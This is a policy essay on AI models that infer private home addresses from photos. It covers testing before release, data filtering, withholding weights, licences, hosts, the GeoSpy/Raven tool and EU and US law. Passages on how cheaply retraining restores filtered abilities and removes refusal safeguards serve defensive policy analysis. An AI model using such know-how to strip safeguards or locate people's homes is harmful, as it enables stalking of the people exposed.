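Photos can become harder to place as they age. Ji and colleagues warn that shops in older test photos may have closed, so a current map can mislead a model that searches for them. That won't help the woman who photographed her haircut, because her porch and house number will probably look the same until she moves.

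## What can those who release, host or sell such models still control?

Developers have a good deal of control before they release a model's weights. They can test how well the model locates people's homes, leave material out of its training data or withhold the weights. The effects of filtering training data last longer than those of training a model to refuse, but filtering is poorly suited to limiting a model's ability to find locations. Once people have downloaded the weights, developers control very little except on their own servers. Most of the remaining control lies with companies that host open models for others and with sellers of location tools.

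### Testing before release

Releasers have to test a model before publishing its weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Shi and colleagues spent less than 20 cents per photo to work out where it was taken. At that rate, testing a model on 500 photos of private homes would cost under $100, not counting the work of collecting them.

The developer should test the model with the further training and tools that users will add. *GeoLocSFT* (2025) reports on training Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to locate photos. The share of photos in one Flickr set that it placed within 25 km of their true location rose from 27.5% to 32.7%. Giving Qwen3-VL-30B map search made a much larger difference in the test by Ji and colleagues, so a developer that tests only the model itself will underestimate what people can do with it.

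The result matters mainly in comparison with models people can already download. If one of them finds homes just as well, releasing another adds little to what a stalker can do, unless the new one is much easier to run. Releasers have more reason to hesitate if their model does better on photos of homes than any model already available to download.

### Does filtering the training data last?

Refusal training leaves the ability in the model, so a little retraining can make it usable again. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that an ability is extremely hard to remove once the base model has it. The alternative is to leave the relevant material out of the training data so that the model never learns the ability.

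In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out text about dangerous biology by discarding documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects, and they withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on biology texts. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

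Rathi and Radford removed individual words and word fragments (tokens) instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

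In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. They then measured how much retraining would restore the lost performance.

| Study | Subject removed | Size of model | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Dangerous biology | 6.9 billion parameters | Withstood up to about 300 million tokens |
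| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | Medicine | 1 billion | Restored with 0.1 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | Medicine | 1 billion | Restored with 2.1 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Restored for $47–79 of computing |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different models and definitions of recovery. But the amounts are all small for anyone who knows how to retrain a model. Two million tokens is roughly the text of fifteen novels. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing even the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable texts.

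That proviso matters a lot in biology. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and that texts on real weapons would be even harder to obtain.

### Why location is harder to filter

Photos with known locations are available for free. *X Marks the Spot* (2026), which describes a new location system, lists several established public collections, including OSV-5M and YFCC-100M. Anyone who wanted to restore a filtered model's ability to locate photos could start with those.

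That sense of place would also be hard to filter out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as toxicity. Location falls between the two, because where a certain tree, kerb or roof tile occurs is a matter of fact, but such facts are scattered through travel writing, news, shop websites and the captions of ordinary pictures. Deleting the coordinates from every training photo would leave nearly all of these facts in the data.

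An experiment by Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, suggests that much of the ability to locate photos comes from general visual knowledge. They built their location system on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images. They then removed their improvements one by one until only an unaltered CLIP remained, with one added layer that turned its output into a region of the map. This version still placed 24% of Street View locations within 25 km and 80% within 750 km. The added layer had been trained on Street View images with known locations, but CLIP itself had received no special training for the task.

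Filtering can also weaken a model on related subjects. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medicine in their models, performance fell more in biology than in general knowledge. Filtering out location could similarly weaken related skills that people want a model to have, such as reading signs and recognising plants and buildings.

A narrower filter is more likely to work. Pages that link named people to home addresses, and property listings that pair photos of rooms with an address, give precise locations and probably make up a small part of the training data. Without them, a model would be less able to say from memory where somebody lives. It could still use such a page if a web search found it, just as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use biological facts supplied with the question. It could also read the house number behind the woman in her haircut photo.

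### Withholding the weights: PIGEON

Haas and colleagues at Stanford University trained two models to locate photos. PIGEON was trained on Street View panoramas and won all six of its matches against a leading GeoGuessr professional. PIGEOTTO was trained on more than four million Flickr and Wikipedia photos, which made it better suited to ordinary snapshots. The researchers published their code but withheld the weights, citing the risk of misuse. Their paper discusses both military applications and privacy.

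PIGEOTTO placed 36.7% of a Flickr test set within 25 km of the true location. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* reports 36.4% for the open-weight Qwen3-VL-30B on the same set, though the test procedures may have differed. PIGEOTTO kept a lead at country scale (72% against 67% within 750 km), but an ordinary downloadable model had roughly caught up with it at city scale little more than two years after the PIGEOTTO paper appeared. The real gap may have closed sooner, because PIGEOTTO trained on Flickr photos and could have benefited from having the same photographers' pictures in its training and test sets.

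The decision to withhold the weights probably prevented little harm. PIGEOTTO came within 1 km for only 11% of those photos, and a capable programmer could have used the published code and public photos to train something similar. But the decision also had few drawbacks, because other researchers could still study the method and few people had a good reason to need the model. For a specialised tool that is ahead of everything available, a two-year delay with so few drawbacks is reasonable.

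Staged access is a compromise in which the developer first runs the model on its own servers, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights some months later. The developer might learn from the logs how often people upload photos of strangers' homes, which it can't do once the model is running on other people's computers.

The developer could also publish a weaker version than the one it hosts. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines a dangerous ability to a small part of a model during training, so that the developer can remove that part from one copy and keep the complete model for trusted users, such as a rescue team. For location, though, the developer would again have to separate knowledge of places from the rest of the model's knowledge of the world.

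### The case for open release

Withholding a general-purpose model would deprive people of far more than withholding PIGEOTTO did, because they use such a model for thousands of other things. They would also lose some privacy protection. Someone posting a photo can use an open-weight model on her own computer to check what the photo reveals without sending it to any company, and a journalist can do the same with a picture from a confidential source.

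Open weights also let outsiders examine a model. Chen and colleagues found the unused privacy signal inside four models by reading their hidden states, which an outsider can't do with a closed model. Liu and colleagues gave priority in their comparison to location methods with public weights and data so that other researchers could repeat the work.

The commercial argument for open-weight models is that they increase competition. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), two Republican chairmen investigating Chinese open-weight models accept that American companies have practical reasons for using them. The models can be capable, cheap and easy to customise, and they reduce dependence on a few proprietary suppliers.

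The argument against open release is that developers lose control of a model once they release it. The chairmen's press release also describes a closed-door demonstration at which terrorism researchers reported that extremists increasingly use "uncensored" models, which lack the original safeguards. In its November report on the same investigation, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) says that removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars.

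Those dangers are serious for cyberattacks, where a new model may do something that no earlier one could. The risk of exposing locations is a weaker reason to withhold a general-purpose model, because any model that understands pictures well will locate some of them, and several such models are already public. Specialised location tools deserve stricter treatment, because almost all of their value lies in this one ability, and people with a good reason to use it can do so through the maker's server.

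### What a licence can do

A developer can publish weights under a licence that forbids tracking people without their consent, but this will not deter someone who is already willing to break stalking laws. The developer would normally have to enforce the licence, because a person whose address the model reveals is not a party to the agreement. To do that, the developer would first have to discover the breach, and it receives no reports from a model running on a user's laptop.

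Licences are easier to enforce against companies, which can be identified and have assets. The House Committee on Homeland Security notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer. A clause against locating private homes could similarly bind a business that built an app on the model.

Even a well-known company's use of a model can escape notice, though. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public found out only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model. IANS doesn't report that Anysphere breached the licence, but the maker of a small location app could presumably hide which model it uses at least as well.

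### Download sites, hosts and app stores

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models for others to download. It can delist a model, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Reviewing every model would also take a long time. According to longform.social, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counted more than 100,000 models on the site derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone. At ten minutes each, those would take one person about eight years of full-time work. A site could more easily search for models whose descriptions advertise finding people, and remove those.

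Companies that run open-weight models as a service have more control, because the photo and the question pass through their servers. They can keep logs and filter out answers that give a private home's address, and they could add the control Chen and colleagues designed.

It is unclear how much of the use of open-weight models passes through such services. The House Committee on Homeland Security reported that Chinese models are already widely used in the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. According to IANS, Airbnb uses customised Qwen models, run on servers in the United States, to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so this use would not appear in the developers' sales figures.

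Business use is a poor guide to what a stalker would do. Somebody with only a phone will mostly depend on a model that runs on a company's server, while somebody with a good graphics card can run a smaller one privately. Filters at the hosts would therefore stop a larger share of impulsive abusers than of determined stalkers or organised profilers. As with refusals, they would work best if all the large hosts adopted them.

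App stores control how easily people find a tool. In the earlier invented example, removing the free location app from a store would prevent $600,000 of harm if the impulsive abusers who used it went back to what they did before. The app's maker could move it to a website, but fewer people would find it there. A store could do much less about a general chatbot app that answers location questions among thousands of others.

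### Choosing the customers: GeoSpy and Raven

A seller that runs its tool on its own servers can still choose its customers, as Graylark did with GeoSpy. Antipov (2026) writes in *Спрятаться не выйдет даже в туалете*, an article on a Russian security news site, that GeoSpy was once open to almost anyone. Graylark restricted it after reports that members of its user community had asked for help stalking women. In April 2026 the company renamed the product Raven, which it now offers to vetted government bodies, police forces and corporate customers.

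The product has also become more precise. GeoSpy mainly estimated where a photo was taken. In Raven's Find Property mode, which is still in beta, the user uploads a picture of a room or façade and selects a supported city. The software compares lasting features such as the layout, floor, cabinets, plumbing and windows with its collection of property photos. It can match a room even if the photo in its collection was taken from another angle in another year.

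In one demonstration, Graylark used a picture of a washing machine and dryer from social media. Within seconds, Raven's top results included a rental in Charlotte, North Carolina, whose Airbnb listing had photos of the same room. Graylark chose this example itself. The Miami-Dade sheriff's office, by contrast, told reporters that it had used GeoSpy in only a few cases, mostly as an experiment, and that none had led to a significant breakthrough or an arrest.

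Raven returns a ranked list of candidate addresses. Graylark warns customers that the similarity score is not the probability of a correct match, and that a person must check the results. An officer who skipped that check could go to the wrong home. Vetting customers wouldn't prevent that mistake or stop an officer from looking up a former girlfriend. To prevent that kind of misuse, Graylark would need to require a case number for each search, record who made it and let an outside auditor inspect the records.

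Graylark's restriction may stay effective longer than the decision to withhold PIGEOTTO did. General-purpose models caught up with PIGEOTTO because its skill came from widely available knowledge. Raven's advantage is the collection of property photos it can search, and a general-purpose model without that collection can't match a photo of someone's bathroom to an old listing.

But the photos come from websites that others can copy. Antipov reports that Airbnb denies working with Graylark and that both Airbnb and Zillow prohibit automated copying, while Graylark has not fully disclosed its sources. A less careful company could assemble a similar collection and sell access to anyone. Property sites could make that harder by removing interior photos once a home is sold or let, when the photos have mostly served their purpose.

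### Where one country's rules stop

The House report shows how little one government can do about weights that are already public. The report addresses national security and dependence on Chinese technology, but a rule about location would face the same obstacle. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report's proposals include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. It also proposes an "AI bill of materials", which would help buyers see which models a product contains.

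These measures would affect contractors, utilities and software companies, but not someone who has downloaded Qwen to their own computer. The House Committee on Homeland Security itself warns that people can adapt a model, rename it and distribute it inside other products without disclosing its origin. Its main remedy, a competitive American open-weight model, would give individuals another model to download.

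The Chinese government could have more influence on future releases, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. The House report mentions accounts that the government has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness with control. President Xi Jinping called for both in a July 2026 speech. A crackdown would slow the arrival of better models, but those already downloaded would keep working.

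The United States can still regulate companies that operate there, including those that run Chinese models. A host in another country could offer the same model without a filter, but a stalker would have to find that host and trust it with his payment details, which is more trouble than opening the chatbot already on his phone.

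## What does the law already require of each party?

Stalking is a crime in the United States and most of Europe, but the law does much less to stop a stalker from finding a victim's home. European data protection law places real duties on a company that handles photos on its own servers, but a company that publishes open weights and never sees the photo owes very little to the person it exposes. American law gives that person fewer rights against either company and protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

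### The asker

The US federal stalking statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2261A, covers anyone who uses an online service to harass or intimidate someone, or to watch them with that aim. The offender must act at least twice, and the conduct must put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or be likely to cause the victim substantial emotional distress. England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 also requires conduct on at least two occasions. Asking a model where a photo was taken is therefore not stalking by itself, though a prosecutor could count it as one of the acts or use the chat log to show the user's intent.

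Doxxing laws mostly punish publication. California Penal Code § 653.2 applies to someone who electronically distributes a person's details, intending to frighten that person and to have others harass or injure them. A man who keeps the address to himself doesn't break this law. Since January 2024, Article 285d of the Dutch criminal code has also covered obtaining a person's identifying details in order to frighten them, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. A man who asks a model for an address could break that law before acting on the answer, although his purpose would be hard to prove if he typed only "Where is it?"

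The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, may not apply to the search, because Article 2(2)(c) exempts what an individual does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", such as keeping an address book. However, the EU's Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a public web page. In *Ryneš* (2014), it refused the exemption to a Czech man who had installed a camera to protect his home after attacks on his family, because the camera also filmed the public footpath and the house opposite.

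A stalker's search is aimed at someone outside his household, as Ryneš's camera was, which suggests that the GDPR applies to it. He could argue that the household exemption covers him because he used a picture already on his phone and told nobody. Even if he is exempt, the chatbot's developer is not, because under recital 18, one of the GDPR's explanatory notes, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for household activities.

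### The platform

Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design and by default. A company must build safeguards into its service and process only the data it needs. It must keep personal data from reaching an unlimited number of people unless the user takes some action. The article doesn't mention photo metadata, but a platform would struggle to defend publishing a photo's coordinates by default, because it can display the picture without them.

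Regulators have enforced the rule on defaults. In September 2022 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €405 million, partly because Instagram had made children's accounts public by default. Two months later it fined the company another €265 million under Article 25, after scrapers had collected the details of about 533 million Facebook users. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held, in a case about the same scraping, that losing control of one's data is enough to entitle a victim to compensation, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate.

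It is less clear whether Article 25 requires a friends-only default for adults, because a platform can argue that an adult who presses "post" on a public network has taken the necessary action.

In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *Russmedia* that a Romanian online marketplace was itself a controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. An unknown person had placed an advertisement on the site that falsely offered a woman's sexual services, with her photos and phone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. Under the ruling, such a marketplace must check advertisements for sensitive data before publishing them, and it can't rely on the usual immunity for hosting. Sensitive data means categories such as health and sex life, so this duty doesn't clearly extend to a photo of a porch.

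The EU's Digital Services Act generally protects platforms from liability for illegal content they don't know about, provided they act quickly once they learn of it. Platforms must also give people a way to report such content. These rules help a woman whose address somebody has posted as a threat, but not a woman whose location AI could work out from a photo she posted of her haircut, because the photo is legal.

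Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have a broader duty under Articles 34 and 35 to assess and reduce systemic risks to fundamental rights, including privacy. They can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover if they don't. A regulator could reasonably expect the assessment to include location inference. The argument would be strongest for an AI assistant that the platform itself provides, like the one that offered to tell Kalie Robins where she lived.

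In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. In *Herrick v. Grindr*, this law protected the dating app Grindr after a user impersonated his former boyfriend, Matthew Herrick, and sent other users to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick said about 1,100 men turned up. He sued Grindr for failing to stop this, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case in 2019.

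That immunity fits a platform that displays a photo posted by a friend, but less well when the platform's own AI works out an address, because nobody else provided the address.

### When is an inferred location personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and Article 4(1) lists location data as something that can identify a person. Personal data can include opinions and deductions. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script were the candidate's personal data. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the same court treated the name of a man's partner as sensitive data because readers could infer his sexual orientation from it.

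An inferred address is personal data if it can be linked to someone. The name of an empty beach relates to nobody. The haircut selfie shows the woman's face, and the stranger knows whose account it came from, so the address clearly relates to her. A picture of a front door with nobody in it is harder to classify, because the stranger knows whose door it is but the developer may not.

A current dispute over the GDPR bears directly on that door. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. One of them would have narrowed the definition, so that data would not necessarily be personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual. A developer could have argued from this that the front door was not personal data on its servers. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the member states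 rejected the change in October 2026 and kept the existing definition. (Developers can still make a weaker version of the argument. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice held in 2025 that pseudonymised data may not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people in it.)

The member states' agreement, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification, is only a negotiating position. Talks on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament has a position too. In early October, Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. Parliament has since paused its negotiations because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv. For now, developers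 have to follow the GDPR as it stands.

### Who controls an answer made on request?

The asker decides the purpose, which is to find out where the photo was taken. The developer decides nearly everything else, such as what the model may answer and how long to keep the picture. For a consumer chatbot, the developer is therefore probably a controller, perhaps jointly with the asker. A developer might prefer to be a processor, which handles data on someone else's instructions, and that may be accurate when it serves a business under contract.

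*Google Spain* (2014) is the closest precedent. The Court of Justice held that Google was a data controller, despite Google's argument that it only indexed pages other people had written. The Court stressed that a search on someone's name can produce a detailed profile from sources that users could hardly have connected by themselves. A chatbot does something similar when it infers an address from a porch and a house number.

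A controller needs a lawful ground for processing personal data. The woman in the photo has not consented, so the developer would normally rely on its "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f), which it must weigh against her rights. That balance favours answering when the location is a cathedral and refusing when it is a private home. The developer therefore has a legal reason to make this distinction, which Yang and colleagues found models make badly.

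She can also object to the processing or demand erasure. But she would have to know that a stranger had asked, and nobody is likely to tell her.

### California's rules on inferences and geolocation

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) treats an inference as personal information when a business uses it to build a profile of someone. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that this includes inferences a business generates itself, even from public records. A 2024 amendment adds that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it.

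Luo and colleagues connect the act to photos in two ways. A postal address is personal information under § 1798.140(v)(1)(A). Precise geolocation is also *sensitive* personal information under § 1798.140(ae)(1)(C), which gives people an extra right to limit how businesses use it. But the act defines precise geolocation as data derived from a device. A phone's GPS reading clearly meets that definition, while an address that a model works out from brickwork and a street sign meets it only if a court accepts that the photo counts as data derived from a device because it came from a phone.

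If courts don't accept that, the act gives stronger protection to a phone's record of where someone drank coffee than to a model's inference about where they live.

The act also excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person has made available to the general public. Hong and colleagues consider such exemptions a shortcoming of existing privacy law and want lawmakers to narrow them. The attorney general's reasoning partly limits the act's exemption, because an inference may count as personal information even if the material behind it doesn't.

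The woman couldn't sue under these provisions anyway, because the CCPA lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches. The attorney general and a state agency enforce the rest. The law also doesn't apply to the stranger, who isn't a business.

### What regulators did to Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photos of faces from public websites and converted each face into a list of numbers. When a police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the software returns matching photos with links to their source pages, which often reveal the person's name. Like a model that locates homes, it uses pictures in a way that the people who published them never expected.

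European regulators rejected the idea that public photos are free for any use. Besides imposing the fines below, they ordered the company to stop collecting photos of people in their countries, and most also ordered it to delete what it had already collected.

| Regulator | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, March 2022 | €20 million | |
| United Kingdom, May 2022 | £7.5 million | A tribunal annulled it in 2023; a higher one reversed that decision in October 2025 and sent the case back |
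| Greece, July 2022 | €20 million | |
| France, October 2022 | €20 million | Another €5.2 million in 2023, because Clearview had not shown that it had complied |
| Netherlands, September 2024 | €30.5 million | The regulator said it was looking into the directors' personal liability |

The fines have been difficult to collect. Clearview has no office in the EU and maintains that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. A regulator's pursuit of the directors suggests that it can't rely on its fines. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers.

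Authorities had more success against parties in their own jurisdiction. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview. In Illinois, where people can sue under a state law on biometric data, the American Civil Liberties Union won a settlement in 2022 that stopped Clearview from selling its database to most private companies across the United States. That lawsuit, brought in the company's own country, changed its business more than tens of millions of euros in European fines did.

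The seller of a location tool would be in a stronger legal position than Clearview in one respect, because EU law protects faces more than buildings. Article 9 of the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data, which includes the numbers that describe a face but not the front of a house. The EU's AI Act now also bans the untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases, but has no equivalent ban for pictures of rooms and façades, which Graylark's Raven searches.

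Deletion orders like these also work poorly for open weights, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Clearview kept its database on its own servers, so regulators could at least identify what it should delete.

### The releaser and the AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if it was trained using more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic calculations) and can generate language, images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties concerns what the model reveals about a person in a photo.

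Open-weight releasers have fewer duties. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the provision, lifts the first two duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model and the weights are public. A releaser can lose this exemption by making money from the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that this includes charging for commercial use and collecting personal data in return for access, unless the data collection is strictly for security. Licences that make large companies negotiate separate terms would therefore probably not qualify for the exemption.

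The exemption also ends once a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Recital 104* confirms that an open licence does not excuse the provider at that point. The provider must test the model, then assess and reduce its risks, which can include risks to fundamental rights. This is the act's best basis for a rule about location, but it is a narrow one. The code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance names four systemic risks: weapons such as chemical and biological ones, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The exposure of people's homes is not among them, so a provider would have to identify it as a further risk.

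Models that people can run at home may also fall below the threshold. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens, would take

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 operations

or about a third of the 10^25 threshold.

Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For this model, that would be about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. Retraining it on 100 million tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^19 operations, roughly one 60,000th of the limit. Hardly anyone who removes a model's refusals, or trains it to locate houses, will become a provider. A person who does must document only their own changes, unless the model poses systemic risk.

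The rules for finished AI systems, such as apps, leave a similar gap. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the act doesn't apply to systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules. A free and open-source app that locates homes might well be exempt.

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The later deadline applies to the Qwen2.5-VL models, which were released in early 2025.

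The EU has already amended the AI Act once. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the changes took effect on July 27, 2026, and delayed the duties for high-risk systems. They also added two prohibitions. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, these have applied since December 2, and one covers systems that create non-consensual intimate material. Lawmakers were willing to ban a specific abuse of AI, but they did not add a ban on using it to find a stranger's home.

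### Product liability from December 9

A new EU law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), comes closer to giving victims a claim. Member states must adopt it by December 9, 2026, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The directive treats software, explicitly including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it was not careless. The injured person doesn't have to be a customer, so a victim could claim against a company whose chatbot she has never used.

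The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data files, but recital 24 states that a privacy infringement should not by itself create liability. If a stranger learns the woman's address and does nothing, she has no claim under the directive. If he attacks her, she may have a claim for her injuries, and for psychological harm if it is medically recognised. Months of ordinary fear would not be enough, though she might still have a claim under the GDPR, which the directive leaves intact.

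Under recital 55 of the directive, a manufacturer's liability for a defective product is not reduced because a third party contributed to the harm, such as a hacker who exploited a security flaw. It can be reduced if the victim was negligent, and the directive's example is a person who fails to install updates. Treating someone as negligent for posting a selfie would go well beyond that example.

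The claimant's main difficulty is proving that the model was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how people can foreseeably use it. Stalking is foreseeable, so a claimant could argue that a chatbot should not give strangers the addresses of private homes. The developer would reply that the model answered correctly and that a rival's stricter model doesn't prove a defect, since under the directive a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

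It could also point out that information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected an Austrian woman's claim against the *Kronen Zeitung* newspaper, which had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The advice hurt her, but the court held that it did not make the newspaper a defective product. A claimant could argue that a chatbot is different because its software generates the harmful answer, whereas the newspaper only printed the advice. No court has yet had the chance to apply the new directive to this question.

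Open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. The exemption does not cover a company that builds a free model into a product it sells, or a supplier who asks for personal data in return for the software, unless the data is for improving security or compatibility. It is debatable whether a large company acts commercially when it publishes weights for free in the hope of attracting customers to its paid services. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it becomes its manufacturer, but a hobbyist who does this for free can probably rely on the exemption.

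Victims in some countries may have to wait for the new rules. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Individuals generally can't use an EU directive against a company until their country has adopted it, so until Austria does, a victim there would have to rely on the old rules.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who have to prove that an AI company was at fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right opposed more regulation.

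### Many hands, one victim

Privacy International uses the phrase "problem of many hands" to describe how hard it is to hold anyone accountable when many people and companies contribute to a harm.

Suppose that in January 2027 a woman in Vienna appears in a friend's public post, standing on her front step. A hobbyist has retrained a Chinese company's open-weight model to locate houses and put the new version online for free. A stranger runs that version on his own computer and finds her house. He waits outside on several evenings, then attacks her. She recovers from her injuries but needs a year of therapy.

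| Party | What it probably owes her | Why the claim may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Compensation for her injuries and therapy | The police may not find him, or he may have no money |
| Friend | Removal of the post; perhaps compensation, since a public post falls outside the household exemption | Few courts would expect a friend to foresee the attack |
| Platform | Removal on request; compensation if its default settings exposed her | The friend chose to post publicly |
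| Company that released the model | Compensation, if the release was commercial and the model was defective | It never handled the photo, and somebody else changed the model |
| Hobbyist | Perhaps compensation under national negligence law | Free software is exempt from the new directive, and the retraining is too small for the AI Act |
| Download site | At most, removal of the model once someone reports it | Existing copies still work |

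A lawyer would most like to sue the company that released the model, because it has money. But the GDPR would be little help, since its duties fall on controllers and processors, and the company took no part in processing her data on the stranger's computer. Recital 78 only encourages software makers to consider data protection. The company would answer a product liability claim by arguing that the hobbyist introduced the defect. Its duties under the AI Act are to regulators and other businesses, so a breach would not in itself entitle her to compensation.

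She could still get compensation from the state. EU countries must have schemes to compensate victims of violent crime, and the new directive suggests that governments could also use compensation schemes for victims who have nobody to sue. But then taxpayers might bear the loss while every party that could have prevented it pays nothing.

Privacy International's description fits the outcome of this case better than its cause. Everyone involved can be identified, except perhaps the stranger, and it is easy to tell what each party did. The victim loses out because of exemptions that are each sensible on their own. Most people would not want a regulator to supervise private albums, make hobbyists insure their free software or hold a website liable for files it doesn't know about.

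Each party can also say that another is responsible. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their medical records in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of images, and asked for their removal. One of the collection's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the creators "are not hosting any of these images". It was true that the creators didn't host the images, but the website's operator could have replied that it had never agreed to supply training data.

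The result is very different if the stranger uses the same retrained model through a paid app that runs on a company's servers. The company receives the photo and produces the address, so it is probably a controller under the GDPR. Because it is also selling a product, it can't use the open-source exemption and would be liable for a defect the hobbyist introduced. If the company is established in the EU or has assets there, the woman can sue someone who can pay.
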